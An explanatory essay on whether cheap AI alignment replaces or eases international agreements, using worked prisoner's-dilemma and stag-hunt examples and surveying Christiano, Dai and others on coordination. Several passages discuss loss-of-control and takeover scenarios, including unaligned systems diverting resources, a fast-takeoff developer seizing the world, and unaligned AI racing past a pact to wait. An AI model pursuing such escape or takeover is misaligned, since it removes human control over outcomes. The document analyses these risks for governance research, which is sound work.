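# Does cheap AI safety replace international agreements or make them easier to reach?

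## What the two claims say and when each would be true

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. A developer that takes alignment seriously spends more on training and testing, releases its products later, and may end up with a system that does less than a careless rival's. Researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax. The size of the tax matters for relations between states because rivals such as the United States and China each have reason to worry that their own precautions will give the other a lead.

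The substitution claim is that a low alignment tax makes binding agreements less necessary, because states will build safe AI without a treaty if it costs hardly more than unsafe AI. The complement claim is that a low tax makes agreements easier to reach and keep, because each party gives up less by signing and gains less by cheating. The first claim is about the need for an agreement and the second about its feasibility, so both can be true at once. Whether they are depends on how far the tax falls and on what else states stand to gain or lose.

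### The alignment tax and the shared danger

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI alignment, define the alignment tax as the extra money, developer time, computing power or lost performance involved in ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. They warn that the word "tax" can mislead because not all of this is money. The tax could range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a total loss of performance, where the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between. The earliest use of the term listed in Wiktionary is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

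Christiano separates ways of paying the tax from ways of reducing it. Contributors to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, count coordination between groups as a way of paying. An international agreement is also a way of paying. The question is then whether reducing the tax removes the need for collective arrangements to pay it or only makes those arrangements less burdensome.

Hope for a low tax depends largely on prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI built with known machine-learning methods. If this research succeeds, a developer can add alignment work while keeping the methods that made its systems capable.

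Whether the safety tax takes the form of money or delay matters as much as its size. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) studied companies and pointed out that responsible development is a particular disadvantage where being first is valuable, because testing takes time. The same applies to states. A government can cover a large bill for safety research without helping its rival much, but a six-month delay may lose it the lead.

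Careless AI development is an international matter because it risks loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside meaningful human control and pursues aims its makers never intended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a possible halt to the development of superintelligence, calls this a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A state that neglects safety therefore bears only part of the damage it risks, while its rival bears the rest and has no say in the decision.

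### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of situations in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, each receives a token sentence on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

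In the general version, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move.

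In an AI rivalry, cooperating means accepting the alignment tax and defecting means skipping it. The rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs fall in a particular order, and a change in the tax can change that order.

### A worked example

The following game is an original illustration with invented numbers. Two equal states are building advanced AI, and each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to make its system safe. Three quantities determine the result:

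- t is the alignment tax, which a state pays if it chooses safety.
- h is expected harm, meaning the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. Each state that skips safety imposes h on itself and h on its rival.
- k measures competitive advantage. A state that skips safety while its rival does not gains kt at the rival's expense.

One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival chooses safety | Rival skips safety |
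|---|---|---|
| **Choose safety** | −t | −t − h − kt |
| **Skip safety** | kt − h | −2h |

If the rival chooses safety, a state that skips it saves t, gains kt and suffers h, so its net gain is (1 + k)t − h. If the rival skips safety, a state that also skips it saves t, avoids losing kt and suffers a further h, so its net gain is the same. Each state therefore makes the same choice whatever it expects the other to do. It chooses safety if (1 + k)t is less than h and skips it if (1 + k)t is more than h.

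Whether the two would be better off with mutual safety is a separate calculation. If both choose safety, each loses t; if both skip it, each loses 2h. Mutual safety is worth its price as long as t is less than 2h. Together the two conditions give three ranges:

- When t is below h/(1 + k), both states choose safety without any agreement.
- When t lies between h/(1 + k) and 2h, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states skip safety if left alone, and both would gain from an agreement that bound them to it.
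- When t is above 2h, mutual safety costs more than the harm it prevents, and there is nothing worth agreeing on.

The upper limit includes the harm a careless state does to both sides, while the lower limit includes only the harm it does to itself. Even with no competitive advantage (k = 0), an agreement would still be useful for taxes between h and 2h, because each state ignores the damage to its neighbour. Competition (a positive k) reduces the lower limit, so an agreement would be useful for some smaller taxes too.

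With h = 10 and k = 1, the limits are 5 and 20. The first three rows below use these values, and the last row uses a different h.

| Tax (t) | Harm (h) | What an agreement gains each side | Temptation to defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | Agreement necessary, hard to keep |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 | Agreement necessary, easier to keep |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | None | Both choose safety unprompted |
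| 8 | 3 | −2 | 13 | Mutual safety not worth its price |

The temptation to defect is what a state gains by breaking an agreement while the other keeps it (T − R in the notation above). When the tax falls from 15 to 8, an agreement becomes more than twice as valuable to each side and the temptation to break it drops by more than two thirds, so the complement claim is true. When the tax falls again, from 8 to 4, the states no longer need the agreement, so the substitution claim is true.

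The substitution claim fails in the middle range, where the tax t is between 5 and 20. In this range, a lower tax makes diplomacy more important because each state loses more without an agreement. The loss is 5 at t = 15, 12 at t = 8, and almost 15 just above t = 5. Once the tax falls below 5, the loss drops to zero.

A state gains the same amount, (1 + k)t − h, from breaking an agreement as it does from skipping safety when there is no agreement. As this gain shrinks, a treaty in this game becomes easier to keep, until the gain reaches zero and the treaty is no longer needed.

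The lower limit depends heavily on k. If k is 4 instead of 1, the limit drops from 5 to 2, and a tax of 4, which created no temptation when k was 1, now leaves each state with a temptation of 10. The game also assumes that the competitive advantage shrinks along with the tax. That is reasonable if a shorter delay means a smaller lead, but it may be wrong in a close race, where even a short delay could lose a state the whole prize. If the advantage is instead fixed at 12 however small the tax, the temptation is t + 12 − 10. This stays above zero for every positive t, so the states would not adopt safety by themselves unless it were free. The substitution claim then fails, but the complement claim still holds because the temptation still falls as the tax does.

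Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation between AI companies: trust that the other side will cooperate, a high value for mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a heavy loss if everyone defects. In the worked game, a lower tax improves the middle three but leaves the loss from mutual defection at 2h.

### Cheap safety and low danger

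If researchers find that alignment training needs few extra hours of computing, t falls. If they find that unaligned systems fail in milder ways than people feared, h falls. Either finding could be reported as showing that AI safety is easier than expected, but the two have different consequences.

If the tax stays at 8 and h falls from 10 to 3, as in the last row of the table, the limits move to 1.5 and 6, and the tax is now above both. Each state skips safety and expects harm of 6, which is better than a tax of 8 to avoid it. The case for an agreement has disappeared because the danger shrank, with no change in the tax.

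An observer would see two rival states and no treaty both in this case and when t = 4 and h = 10. When t = 4 and h = 10, both states run safe systems. In this case neither does, and the absence of a treaty is tolerable only as long as the estimate of h = 3 is correct. If h is still 10, each state loses 20, whereas an agreement would have held the loss to 8. Anyone who argues that agreements have become unnecessary therefore has to specify whether the alignment tax or the harm from neglecting safety has fallen, because a low alignment tax does not ensure that neglect is harmless.

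A more elaborate model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a similar result about danger. Two firms choose their speed of development from moment to moment and share a risk of disaster whenever the leading system exceeds a safety threshold. When the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint, which the paper calls pacing, is not. The reverse holds when the risk is high, and both are equilibria at intermediate levels. Shared danger makes restraint worthwhile, so reducing the danger weakens both the motive to cooperate and the need to.

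### Agreements to meet a standard and agreements to stop

So far, "agreement" has meant a promise to build AI safely. Under such a safety-standard agreement, the parties keep building and competing, but all meet stated safety requirements. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies can stop competing over how little they spend on safety and still compete over research and development.

Under a pause agreement, or moratorium, the parties go further and stop or delay some AI development. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose between racing with standard precautions, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and halting temporarily. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

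A state that joins a pause gives up the benefit of the AI itself, and a lower alignment tax does not reduce that loss. Suppose that in the worked game each state expects a benefit of 12 from building advanced AI, with h = 10 as before. (The earlier payoffs omit this benefit because both states receive it whether or not they choose safety.) Compared with both states skipping safety, a pause spares each state 20 in harm and loses it 12 in benefit, for a gain of 8 at any level of the tax. A safety-standard agreement gains each state 5 at t = 15 and 12 at t = 8, so the states do better to pause when the tax is high and to continue under common rules when it is low.

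A low safety tax may even make a pause harder to keep. A state that breaks a pause gets the 12 and whatever lead comes with it, minus either the tax if it builds safely or the harm to itself if it does not, whichever is smaller. Without counting the lead, at t = 15 it would skip safety and come out 2 ahead. At t = 4 it would come out 8 ahead, though it would build safely and endanger nobody. The complement claim therefore applies to safety-standard agreements, and in this example the reverse is true for pause agreements.

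A low safety tax could still help end a pause by meeting the condition set for lifting it. But a low tax doesn't prove that a safety method works, and people who call for a halt until scientists agree on safety are asking for that proof.

### What the game omits

**Repetition.** States deal with each other year after year and can respond to a breach. Askell and colleagues note that one-shot games therefore tend to be too pessimistic. Suppose the states in the worked game choose again every year, and one breach ends the agreement for good. At t = 15, a state that breaches gains 20 once and loses 5 in every later year, so it keeps its word only if it gives next year at least four fifths of the weight it gives this year. At t = 8, it gains 6 and loses 12 a year, so a weight of one third is enough. Repetition therefore strengthens the complement claim, because cheaper safety lets less patient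 governments sustain an agreement, possibly without a formal treaty.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a compatible result in a different way. Their model has no direct tax on safety, so the nearest equivalent to a falling tax is faster progress in safety research, which lets a firm develop more quickly without adding risk. Faster progress makes pacing an equilibrium under more conditions and racing an equilibrium under fewer. Racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. They model firms, and suggest only tentatively that the results might extend to competition between the United States and China.

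**Trust.** In the worked game, a state's best choice never depends on what it expects its rival to do, because the game assumes that harms add up, so two careless states do twice the damage of one. Harms from loss of control may not add up this way, since a second uncontrolled system would do little further damage if one were enough to ruin everyone. Suppose instead that each state suffers a single harm of 10 if one or both skip safety, and take t = 4 again. If a state expects its rival to choose safety, it does best to choose safety too, losing 4 instead of 6. If it expects its rival to skip safety, it does best to skip it too, losing 10 instead of 18. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which both states prefer mutual safety but each will choose it only if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues find a region of this kind in their own model.

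This seriously qualifies the substitution claim. A tax of 4 removes the temptation to cheat but not the fear that the other side will skip safety, so an agreement can still help by settling what each side expects the other to do. Such an agreement would be easy to keep, and the loss from wrongly trusting the other side (8 in this example) shrinks as the tax falls.

Governments don't know t or h in advance, so they act on their estimates. If the tax t is 8 and one state estimates h at 10 while the other estimates it at 3, the first expects to gain 12 from an agreement and the second expects to lose 2. A lower tax narrows this kind of disagreement. If t were 4, the first state would choose safety even without an agreement. The second would still skip safety on its own, but it would expect to gain 2 from an agreement.

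**Unequal states.** Suppose one state has a tax of 4 and the other a tax of 8, with h = 10 and k = 1 for both. The first chooses safety regardless. The second skips it and loses only 2, since its competitive gain of 8 offsets most of the harm of 10. It would lose 8 under an agreement, so it has no reason to sign. The first state would gain 18 if the second signed, so it could afford to pay the second to join. Without a payment or a threat, cheap safety in one country produces neither an agreement nor safety in the other country.

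**Verification.** The game also assumes that each side can tell whether the other is complying, which in practice requires spending money and giving up secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that defects can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A low alignment tax reduces what a state gains by cheating, but it does not make cheating easier to detect.

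## What the prosaic-alignment authors argued, 2016 to 2021

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI for part of this period, wrote repeatedly about how the cost of safe AI affects coordination. He argued both that cheap safety reduces the need for international agreements and that it makes them easier to reach. He also thought that the world would eventually need global coordination even if researchers solved alignment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubted that alignment would be as cheap as Christiano hoped or that coordination would follow as easily.

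### What makes an alignment method competitive

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano set three requirements for an alignment method. It should work even when an adversary influences the AI's environment, keep working as the underlying learning systems improve, and be competitive, meaning it adds little overhead and reduces performance only slightly. He later included the essay in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence that also contains his "Prosaic AI alignment".

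Christiano asks how much a developer has to sacrifice to build a safe AI system, since anyone can avoid building an unsafe one by building a spreadsheet instead. Ideally, an aligned system would need no extra engineering for each domain and not much more data or computing power, and its developer could use any technique that a careless rival could use.

Christiano would accept somewhat less than this. He counts a method as a success if its overhead is sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Suppose the overhead grows with the square root of a project's size. A project of 100 units uses 10 on alignment, or 10%, while a project of a million units uses 1,000, or 0.1%. The total overhead keeps rising, but it matters less and less to the competition between developers. A method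 that always takes 10% fails the test, even if most developers could accept 10%.

The sublinear test is about the long run, so a method could pass it and still impose a large tax on the first dangerous systems. In the example, the tax starts at 10% and only later falls to 0.1%. If two rival states are about equally advanced when their systems first become dangerous, they have to decide whether to accept the 10% tax, and the prospect of a lower one later may not help them.

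Christiano demands competitive methods partly to guard against wishful thinking. It is easy to see that a method which forbids some useful technique is uncompetitive, but very hard to say how uncompetitive it is. Researchers who accept an unspecified disadvantage can therefore persuade themselves too easily that it will be bearable. His demand should not be read as a forecast that competitive methods exist.

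The rest of his case concerns coordination. If nobody knows how to build competitive aligned AI, he argues, developers have to give up efficiency to keep control of their systems, and the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. A government could prevent this by requiring investment in alignment or restricting deployment, but that is difficult even within one country. It is harder between countries, because a state that handicaps its own AI industry may lose out to a less prudent competitor. Christiano concludes that "you can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques".

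He adds that society will be able and willing to give up some efficiency for alignment, but that the more it has to give up, the harder it will be to coordinate. He wants researchers to make coordination as easy as possible. This treats their work as a complement to coordination, and it assumes that some coordination will still be necessary.

This passage makes only half of the substitution claim, that inefficient safety methods require coordination. It doesn't follow that efficient methods make coordination unnecessary. Christiano gives the other half in another essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where he writes that AI systems that are both efficient and safe would address the most serious concerns about AI risk regardless of how well society coordinates.

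### How large a gap society could handle

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* defines an efficient system as one that does its job as cheaply and effectively as any other that people could build with available technology. A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want. Christiano measures safety by the expected fraction of a system's output that its user captures. The rest goes to ends the user did not choose.

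These definitions make it possible to work out when a self-interested user would choose safety. Suppose the best unsafe system produces 100 units and its user keeps 95 of them. A safe system with 90% efficiency produces 90 units, all of which the user keeps, so a self-interested user picks the unsafe system. If the user could keep only 80 of the unsafe system's 100 units, the safe system would be the better choice even without a law or treaty.

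Christiano notes that many futurists expect systems to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. The fraction can then represent a probability. Keeping 95 units on average means a 95% chance of keeping everything and a 5% chance of losing everything. A user who looks only at expected output would run that 5% risk to avoid losing 10% of output. As in the worked game earlier, the user counts only their own loss, although the diverted resources may also harm everyone else.

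The size of the efficiency gap matters because advantages compound. If safe investments grow by 5% a year, unsafe investments that are ten times as productive grow by 50% a year, and over a decade they increase about 35-fold relative to the safe ones. If the unsafe investments are only 10% more productive, they grow by 5.5% a year and gain about 5% on the safe ones over the decade. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage would increase relative influence 30-fold to 1,000-fold per decade, depending on whether the baseline is average growth or the return on other capital. At the top of that range, unsafe investments that started at a thousandth of the world's resources would match all the rest within ten years.

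He therefore thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. The arithmetic of compounding supports the contrast, but the probabilities themselves are his judgments about politics.

Christiano therefore thinks that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% does more good than raising it from 1% to 10%, because society probably fails at either 1% or 10%. He considers going from 90% to 100% less urgent, because social measures have a good chance of making up the difference. Some of these measures might be informal. He expects engineers to prefer projects that they see as good for humanity, which would put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage.

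He would be surprised if states managed to coordinate to block unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI, a task he compares to nuclear disarmament. If unsafe AI were only modestly more efficient, he thinks international coordination might not be necessary, because the most efficient jurisdictions could act alone, and their regulation would need to make unsafe projects only slightly harder.

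This is a version of the substitution claim in which national law takes the place of a treaty. A country whose AI industry is 20% more efficient than its rival's can require precautions that reduce efficiency by 10% and still be ahead, at 108 to the rival's 100. Christiano gave a similar rule of thumb in a later online comment, saying that if the leaders in the field are willing to invest in safety, the world could survive a degree of uncompetitiveness roughly in line with their lead. If the lead is only 3%, a country that takes the same precautions alone will fall behind.

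National law in the leading country does not stop the rival from building unsafe systems. Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. In Christiano's model, unsafe systems gradually divert resources, so the damage grows with the share of the world economy they control, and a safe majority can tolerate a small unsafe minority. He warns that many unsafe systems may not fit this model. If one uncontrolled system could ruin everyone, the leading country's caution would not protect it from the rival.

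The same applies to people who choose unsafe AI for reasons other than profit. Christiano mentions people who might share an unsafe system's goals, or who value the spread of intelligence for its own sake. When safe AI is just as efficient, these people have no economic advantage and their influence does not grow. But if a single system could cause a catastrophe, governments would still have to stop them, and might need each other's help.

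Christiano also considers a world in which AI goes from unimpressive to radically superhuman in days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anybody else caught up. If making its system safe made it ten times less efficient, the takeover would need ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if competitors were close behind. A treaty would be unnecessary in this scenario, despite the enormous alignment tax, because the first developer would have no effective rivals. Christiano thinks the scenario is unlikely, and he is somewhat sceptical that such a takeover would be feasible or desirable.

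### Paying the tax and reducing it

Christiano distinguishes paying the alignment tax from reducing it. He counts laws and treaties as ways of paying it, along with persuading individual developers to accept it. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing algorithms they already know how to align, or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

Suppose the most capable algorithm scores 100 on some measure but nobody can align it, while an algorithm that researchers can align scores 80. The tax is 20. If researchers improve the second algorithm until it scores 95, the tax falls to 5. It also falls to 5 if they learn to align the first algorithm and the aligned version scores 95. The first gain is less durable, because the tax grows again if others improve the unaligned algorithm faster.

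Christiano's prosaic programme mostly follows the second route. In an online exchange with Dai, he said he wanted a general recipe for turning the products of an ordinary AI research programme, such as its hardware, model designs and training algorithms, into an aligned system that could compete with whatever the programme would otherwise produce.

Dai objected that even if there were recipes for projects A and B, a developer could combine A and B into a more efficient unaligned system that neither recipe could match. Christiano replied that he hoped to get A working, then B, then their combination, prioritizing the combinations developers seemed most likely to use. He expected some interactions to cause new problems.

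The exchange matters for agreements because it implies that the tax can rise again after it has fallen. States that relied on cheap safety instead of a treaty would need alignment research to keep pace with each new technique. States with a safety-standard agreement would face the same rise in cost, but they would at least have a forum for deciding how to share it.

### Solving alignment as a way to gain time

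In *Handling destructive technology* (November 2016), Christiano considered the objection that his own work on "AI control" (his earlier term for alignment) was just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to global coordination. On this view, if humanity learns to coordinate before it develops powerful AI, it will be safe whether or not researchers have solved control in advance. If it never learns to, some later technology will destroy it anyway. Christiano accepted this reasoning but still thought the work valuable, because humanity might learn to coordinate after AI arrives and before the next great hazard.

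He used "a house in order" to mean far more than a shared safety standard. In a discussion with readers, he explained that a fully coordinated society would be safe even if building superhuman AI would immediately destroy the world, because nobody would get as far as building it. To show that such coordination was conceivable, he described a single authority with exclusive access to all technology developed since 1950. It would control semiconductor factories and data centres and prevent criminals from building parallel ones.

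Several readers called this a dystopia, and one asked how well nuclear controls had worked against North Korea. Christiano answered that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it, and that the world had kept most actors, though not all, from developing nuclear weapons. The coordination in this essay is thus closer to a permanent, universal ban than to an agreement between states that keep competing under common rules. A low alignment tax would make common rules easier to accept, but it would not make anyone more willing to live under an authority that enforced such a ban.

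Christiano later expressed the argument as a simple model in his exchange with Dai. P1 is the probability that humanity coordinates before it develops AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem. P2 is the probability that it coordinates before the next hazard after that. P2 includes the cases counted in P1, so it cannot be smaller than P1.

Without a solution to control, humanity survives only if it coordinates before dangerous AI arrives, with probability P1. With a solution, it survives the arrival of AI in any case. If no later hazard exists, it is then safe, and the solution has raised its chances from P1 to 1. If there is a later hazard, it survives with probability P2, and the solution has raised its chances from P1 to P2. With P1 = 0.2 and P2 = 0.6, the results are:

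| | Chance of survival, control unsolved | Chance of survival, control solved | Value of solving control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No later hazard** | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − P1 = 0.8 |
| **A later hazard** | 0.2 | 0.6 | P2 − P1 = 0.4 |

The later hazard halves the value of solving control, which is the largest reduction Christiano argued it would cause. His argument assumes that if humanity has not coordinated before AI, it has at least a one-half probability of doing so between AI and the next hazard. That probability is (P2 − P1)/(1 − P1), which here is 0.4/0.8, or exactly one half, so these values only just satisfy his assumption. If P2 were 0.3, the hazard would reduce the value of solving control to an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.1.

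Both claims hold in this model. Solving control is a substitute for coordination before dangerous AI arrives, and makes coordination more valuable afterwards. If there is no later hazard, raising P1 from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the value of a solution from 0.8 to 0.5, because humanity is more likely to survive without one. If control is unsolved, raising P2 from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves nothing unless P1 rises too, because the AI catastrophe comes first. If control is solved, the same increase adds 0.2 to the chance of survival.

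The model leaves out the alignment tax, since researchers either solve control or fail to, and nobody has to be persuaded to use the solution. In practice, a solution that made AI less efficient would help only if enough developers adopted it. Suppose, for illustration, that whenever society had not already coordinated fully, it would achieve this adoption with a probability of 0.75 if the efficiency gap were 10% and 0.1 if it were tenfold. With P2 = 0.6, the value of the solution would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 for the small gap and to 0.04 for the large one. In this extended model, a method with a smaller efficiency gap is worth more because it requires less coordination before AI arrives, but it does not change the later problem.

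### Dai's doubts about later coordination

Christiano had offered the model in reply to Dai, who worried that even well-aligned AI systems might have to settle difficult philosophical questions quickly, such as how to bargain or merge with other AI systems, and that mistakes could waste much of the future's potential. Christiano treated such mistakes as a hazard that a coordinated society could avoid, much as it could avoid using a destructive technology.

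Dai found the assumed one-half probability of coordinating in time "really high". In his paraphrase, *Handling destructive technology* had argued only that AI could be as helpful for improving coordination as for creating destructive technology, and he did not see how this led to an even chance. The objection is strong, because if AI speeds up diplomacy and weapons research equally, a society that would have developed destructive weapons before it could coordinate will still do so. To support his estimate, Christiano needs some reason to think that AI would help coordination more than weapons research.

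He did suggest one such reason in the discussion with readers. He thought powerful AI would make it significantly easier for an authority to enforce limits on technology, and that a stable authority might be impossible without progress on AI control. If so, aligned AI would help states monitor and enforce agreements, as well as making those agreements less burdensome. The help with monitoring and enforcement comes from having capable and trustworthy AI, so it would exist even if the alignment tax had been high, as long as somebody had built such AI anyway.

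Dai also rejected the comparison between philosophical problems and destructive technologies. Dai argued that almost any AI system, aligned or not, would try to prevent a technology that destroyed everything. But an unaligned system might benefit from a philosophical problem, because aligned systems would have to wait for slower humans to think it through. The unaligned system would have no reason to join a global pact to wait, and would move ahead as fast as it could. Another participant replied that unaligned systems might have complicated values of their own to work out, and so might face delays too.

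If Dai is right, alignment has a hidden drawback, which is that humans need time to deliberate. Aligned systems would therefore be slower than their rivals even if aligning them took almost no extra engineering. An agreement to wait would then have to bind or disarm parties that benefit when others wait.

### Dai's doubts about cheap alignment

Dai thought it unlikely that AI could be aligned to complex human values without extra cost. He argued that aligned systems would be more complex than unaligned ones, and so would cost more to design, program, maintain and secure. An AI system with a human controller at its core gives attackers a target that a system with a simple fixed goal lacks. Its developers would also have to make sure that each new version stayed aligned.

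Christiano answered that he hoped the extra work would be sublinear, not zero. When another participant said that safety and performance would trade off strongly, Christiano agreed that there would be some trade-off and asked how large it would be. He saw no reason why the extra work should obviously be around 100% rather than 1%. For running costs, both an extra 1,000% and an extra 0.1% seemed plausible to him. He guessed that the overhead would be sublinear but granted that a linear overhead was also quite plausible.

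Dai's argument shows that the tax is probably above zero, which Christiano did not dispute. But it gives little indication of whether the tax is 1% or 100%, and the case for a treaty depends on its size. The participant who expected strong trade-offs proposed to work directly on the coordination problem before AI development took off. Christiano called this a good project and said he would like to see more people working on it.

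They also disagreed about whether researchers could learn the size of the tax in time. Christiano expected that for any way of building AI, researchers would probably find either an efficient method of aligning it or a clear argument that no such method exists. He thought such an argument could help persuade people to abandon that way of building AI or to accept other measures against the danger. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he wrote that knowing exactly how impossible the problem is would help society build the institutions it would need.

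Dai doubted that such arguments would be available. He thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly could exist but would take more time and money to build, for many "messy" reasons. A proof that one approach fails would rule out only a tiny part of the possibilities, so people who did not want to coordinate could always say that another approach would work. Christiano replied that showing people that a particular research programme was dangerous would be enough.

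This dispute complicates the complement claim. A high alignment tax makes an agreement harder to keep, but convincing evidence of a high tax may make governments more willing to seek an agreement. An uncertain tax could be the worst case for diplomacy, because each government can hope that its own developers will find a low-tax method before the danger arrives.

### Competitive pressure and how people respond to it

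Christiano returned to rivalry in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason for the problem. He argued that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could opt out of the risk and take things slowly, but in reality faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources. For example, everyone would expect a country ten years ahead of another to expand into space first and claim more there.

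He qualified this by saying that even without competition, people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. He guessed that the remaining problem might be a third as large. If so, a treaty that ended all competitive pressure would still leave a substantial danger from impatience. Cheap alignment would help with both competition and impatience, since an impatient developer also has less reason to skip precautions that take little extra work.

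He described two solutions. Developers could somehow coordinate to overcome the pressure, or researchers could make enough technical progress that safety and effectiveness no longer conflicted. He was very uncertain how feasible it would be to agree not to race to the bottom on safety. He also thought that early developers of advanced AI would probably have little room to slow down, because other AI would already be almost as good as theirs. This weakens his suggestion that leaders could give up some of their lead to improve safety.

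Although Christiano concentrated on technical work, he told 80,000 Hours that people's behaviour, including how much they invest in safety and how well they reach agreements, mattered more than the amount of technical research done in advance. He ranked behaviour as the second-largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, after the difficulty of the technical problem. But he thought a 10% increase in advance research would be incredibly cheap, while a comparable change in people's behaviour would be "a kind of epic project". In the exchange with Dai, he said he suspected that work on AI control was more effective than work on getting humanity's house in order, but that the comparison mattered little to his own choice because of his comparative advantage.

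In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Paul Christiano listed several "saving throws", or separate chances to avoid disaster (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). The alignment problem might not exist. If it does, people might cope with it as it arises, or researchers might solve it on paper beforehand. If neither works, people might decline to build AI that destroys what they value.

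If three such chances were independent and each failed half the time, all three would fail one time in eight. Christiano did not think they were independent, because an incompetent society would be more likely to fail at both research and coordination. He also thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another, so a fairly good alignment method and fairly restrained developers might succeed together where either alone would fail. The two claims describe the same trade-off here, since a cheaper method reduces the restraint people need and makes it more likely that the restraint they have is enough.

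He told AI Impacts that people would be less likely to build unaligned AI if everyone could see that trial and error was bound to fail, because more people could then act on that knowledge. He expected the evidence to become clearer if alignment really was very hard. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were more pessimistic about alignment, thought that the case was already strong and that people remained unconvinced.

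By 2021 he was also discussing what would happen if people relied on AI systems that were not doing what they wanted. On AXRP, a podcast hosted by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, he said that people might have no good way to opt out if AI were a really efficient way to get things done and nothing else came close, and that this "might be a very hard coordination problem". A cheap alignment method would spare people this problem if it arrived before they came to rely on such systems, but after that they would still have to recognise that the systems were not doing what they wanted and agree to replace them.

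Christiano estimated that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He thought thorough preparation might cut this loss to 5%, but called all his figures "very made up". His essays and Dai's replies explain why a lower alignment tax should make coordination easier or less necessary, but neither had observed a government deciding whether to pay for safe AI. When AI Impacts asked what evidence could change his mind, Christiano mentioned the behaviour of more powerful AI systems and progress in alignment research. He also said he knew little about the relevant institutions and could learn a good deal from how well they solved similar problems.

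## Why some authors want agreements even if safety is cheap

Christiano expected the world to need coordination eventually, because some later technology might be as dangerous as AI. Other authors think states would need agreements about AI itself, even if every developer could align its systems for almost nothing. One argument is that aligned systems still serve rival owners, who can go to war, misuse them or compete in ways that harm everyone. Another is that agreements would serve as insurance, because nobody knows the alignment tax in advance, and if it turned out to be high, governments might need years to build the means to act together.

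### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

Better alignment makes an AI system more useful to a user planning an invasion or a terrorist attack, unless its developer has also trained it to refuse.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in, meaning a lasting bad order such as a global dictatorship. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they rate four possible futures for each danger:

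| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build the capacity to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States restrain each other by threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

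If alignment became free and everyone used it, the ratings for loss of control would all fall to low, but the American project would still be rated high for war and lock-in. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favour a halt. The four dangers may also affect one another. A government that no longer feared losing control of its AI might race harder, which would make war more likely.

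Agreements on these other dangers would also differ from a safety-standard agreement. They might limit military uses of AI or restrict who can obtain the most dangerous models. A low alignment tax doesn't make such limits any easier to accept.

### Critch's automated companies

Andrew Critch, a computer scientist, thought competition could be fatal even where each AI system served its owner fairly well. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort research by the number of people delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to. Alignment researchers usually study single/single delegation, in which one person or organisation relies on one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems.

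Critch and Krueger question whether solving the single/single case (one AI system serving one human stakeholder) is enough, and they assign it only twelve of their twenty-nine research directions. They list development races and the economic displacement of humans as hazards in their own right, and they allow that people might deploy a misaligned system on purpose. Their aim is to show researchers how to work on such risks, so they don't argue that any of them is likely.

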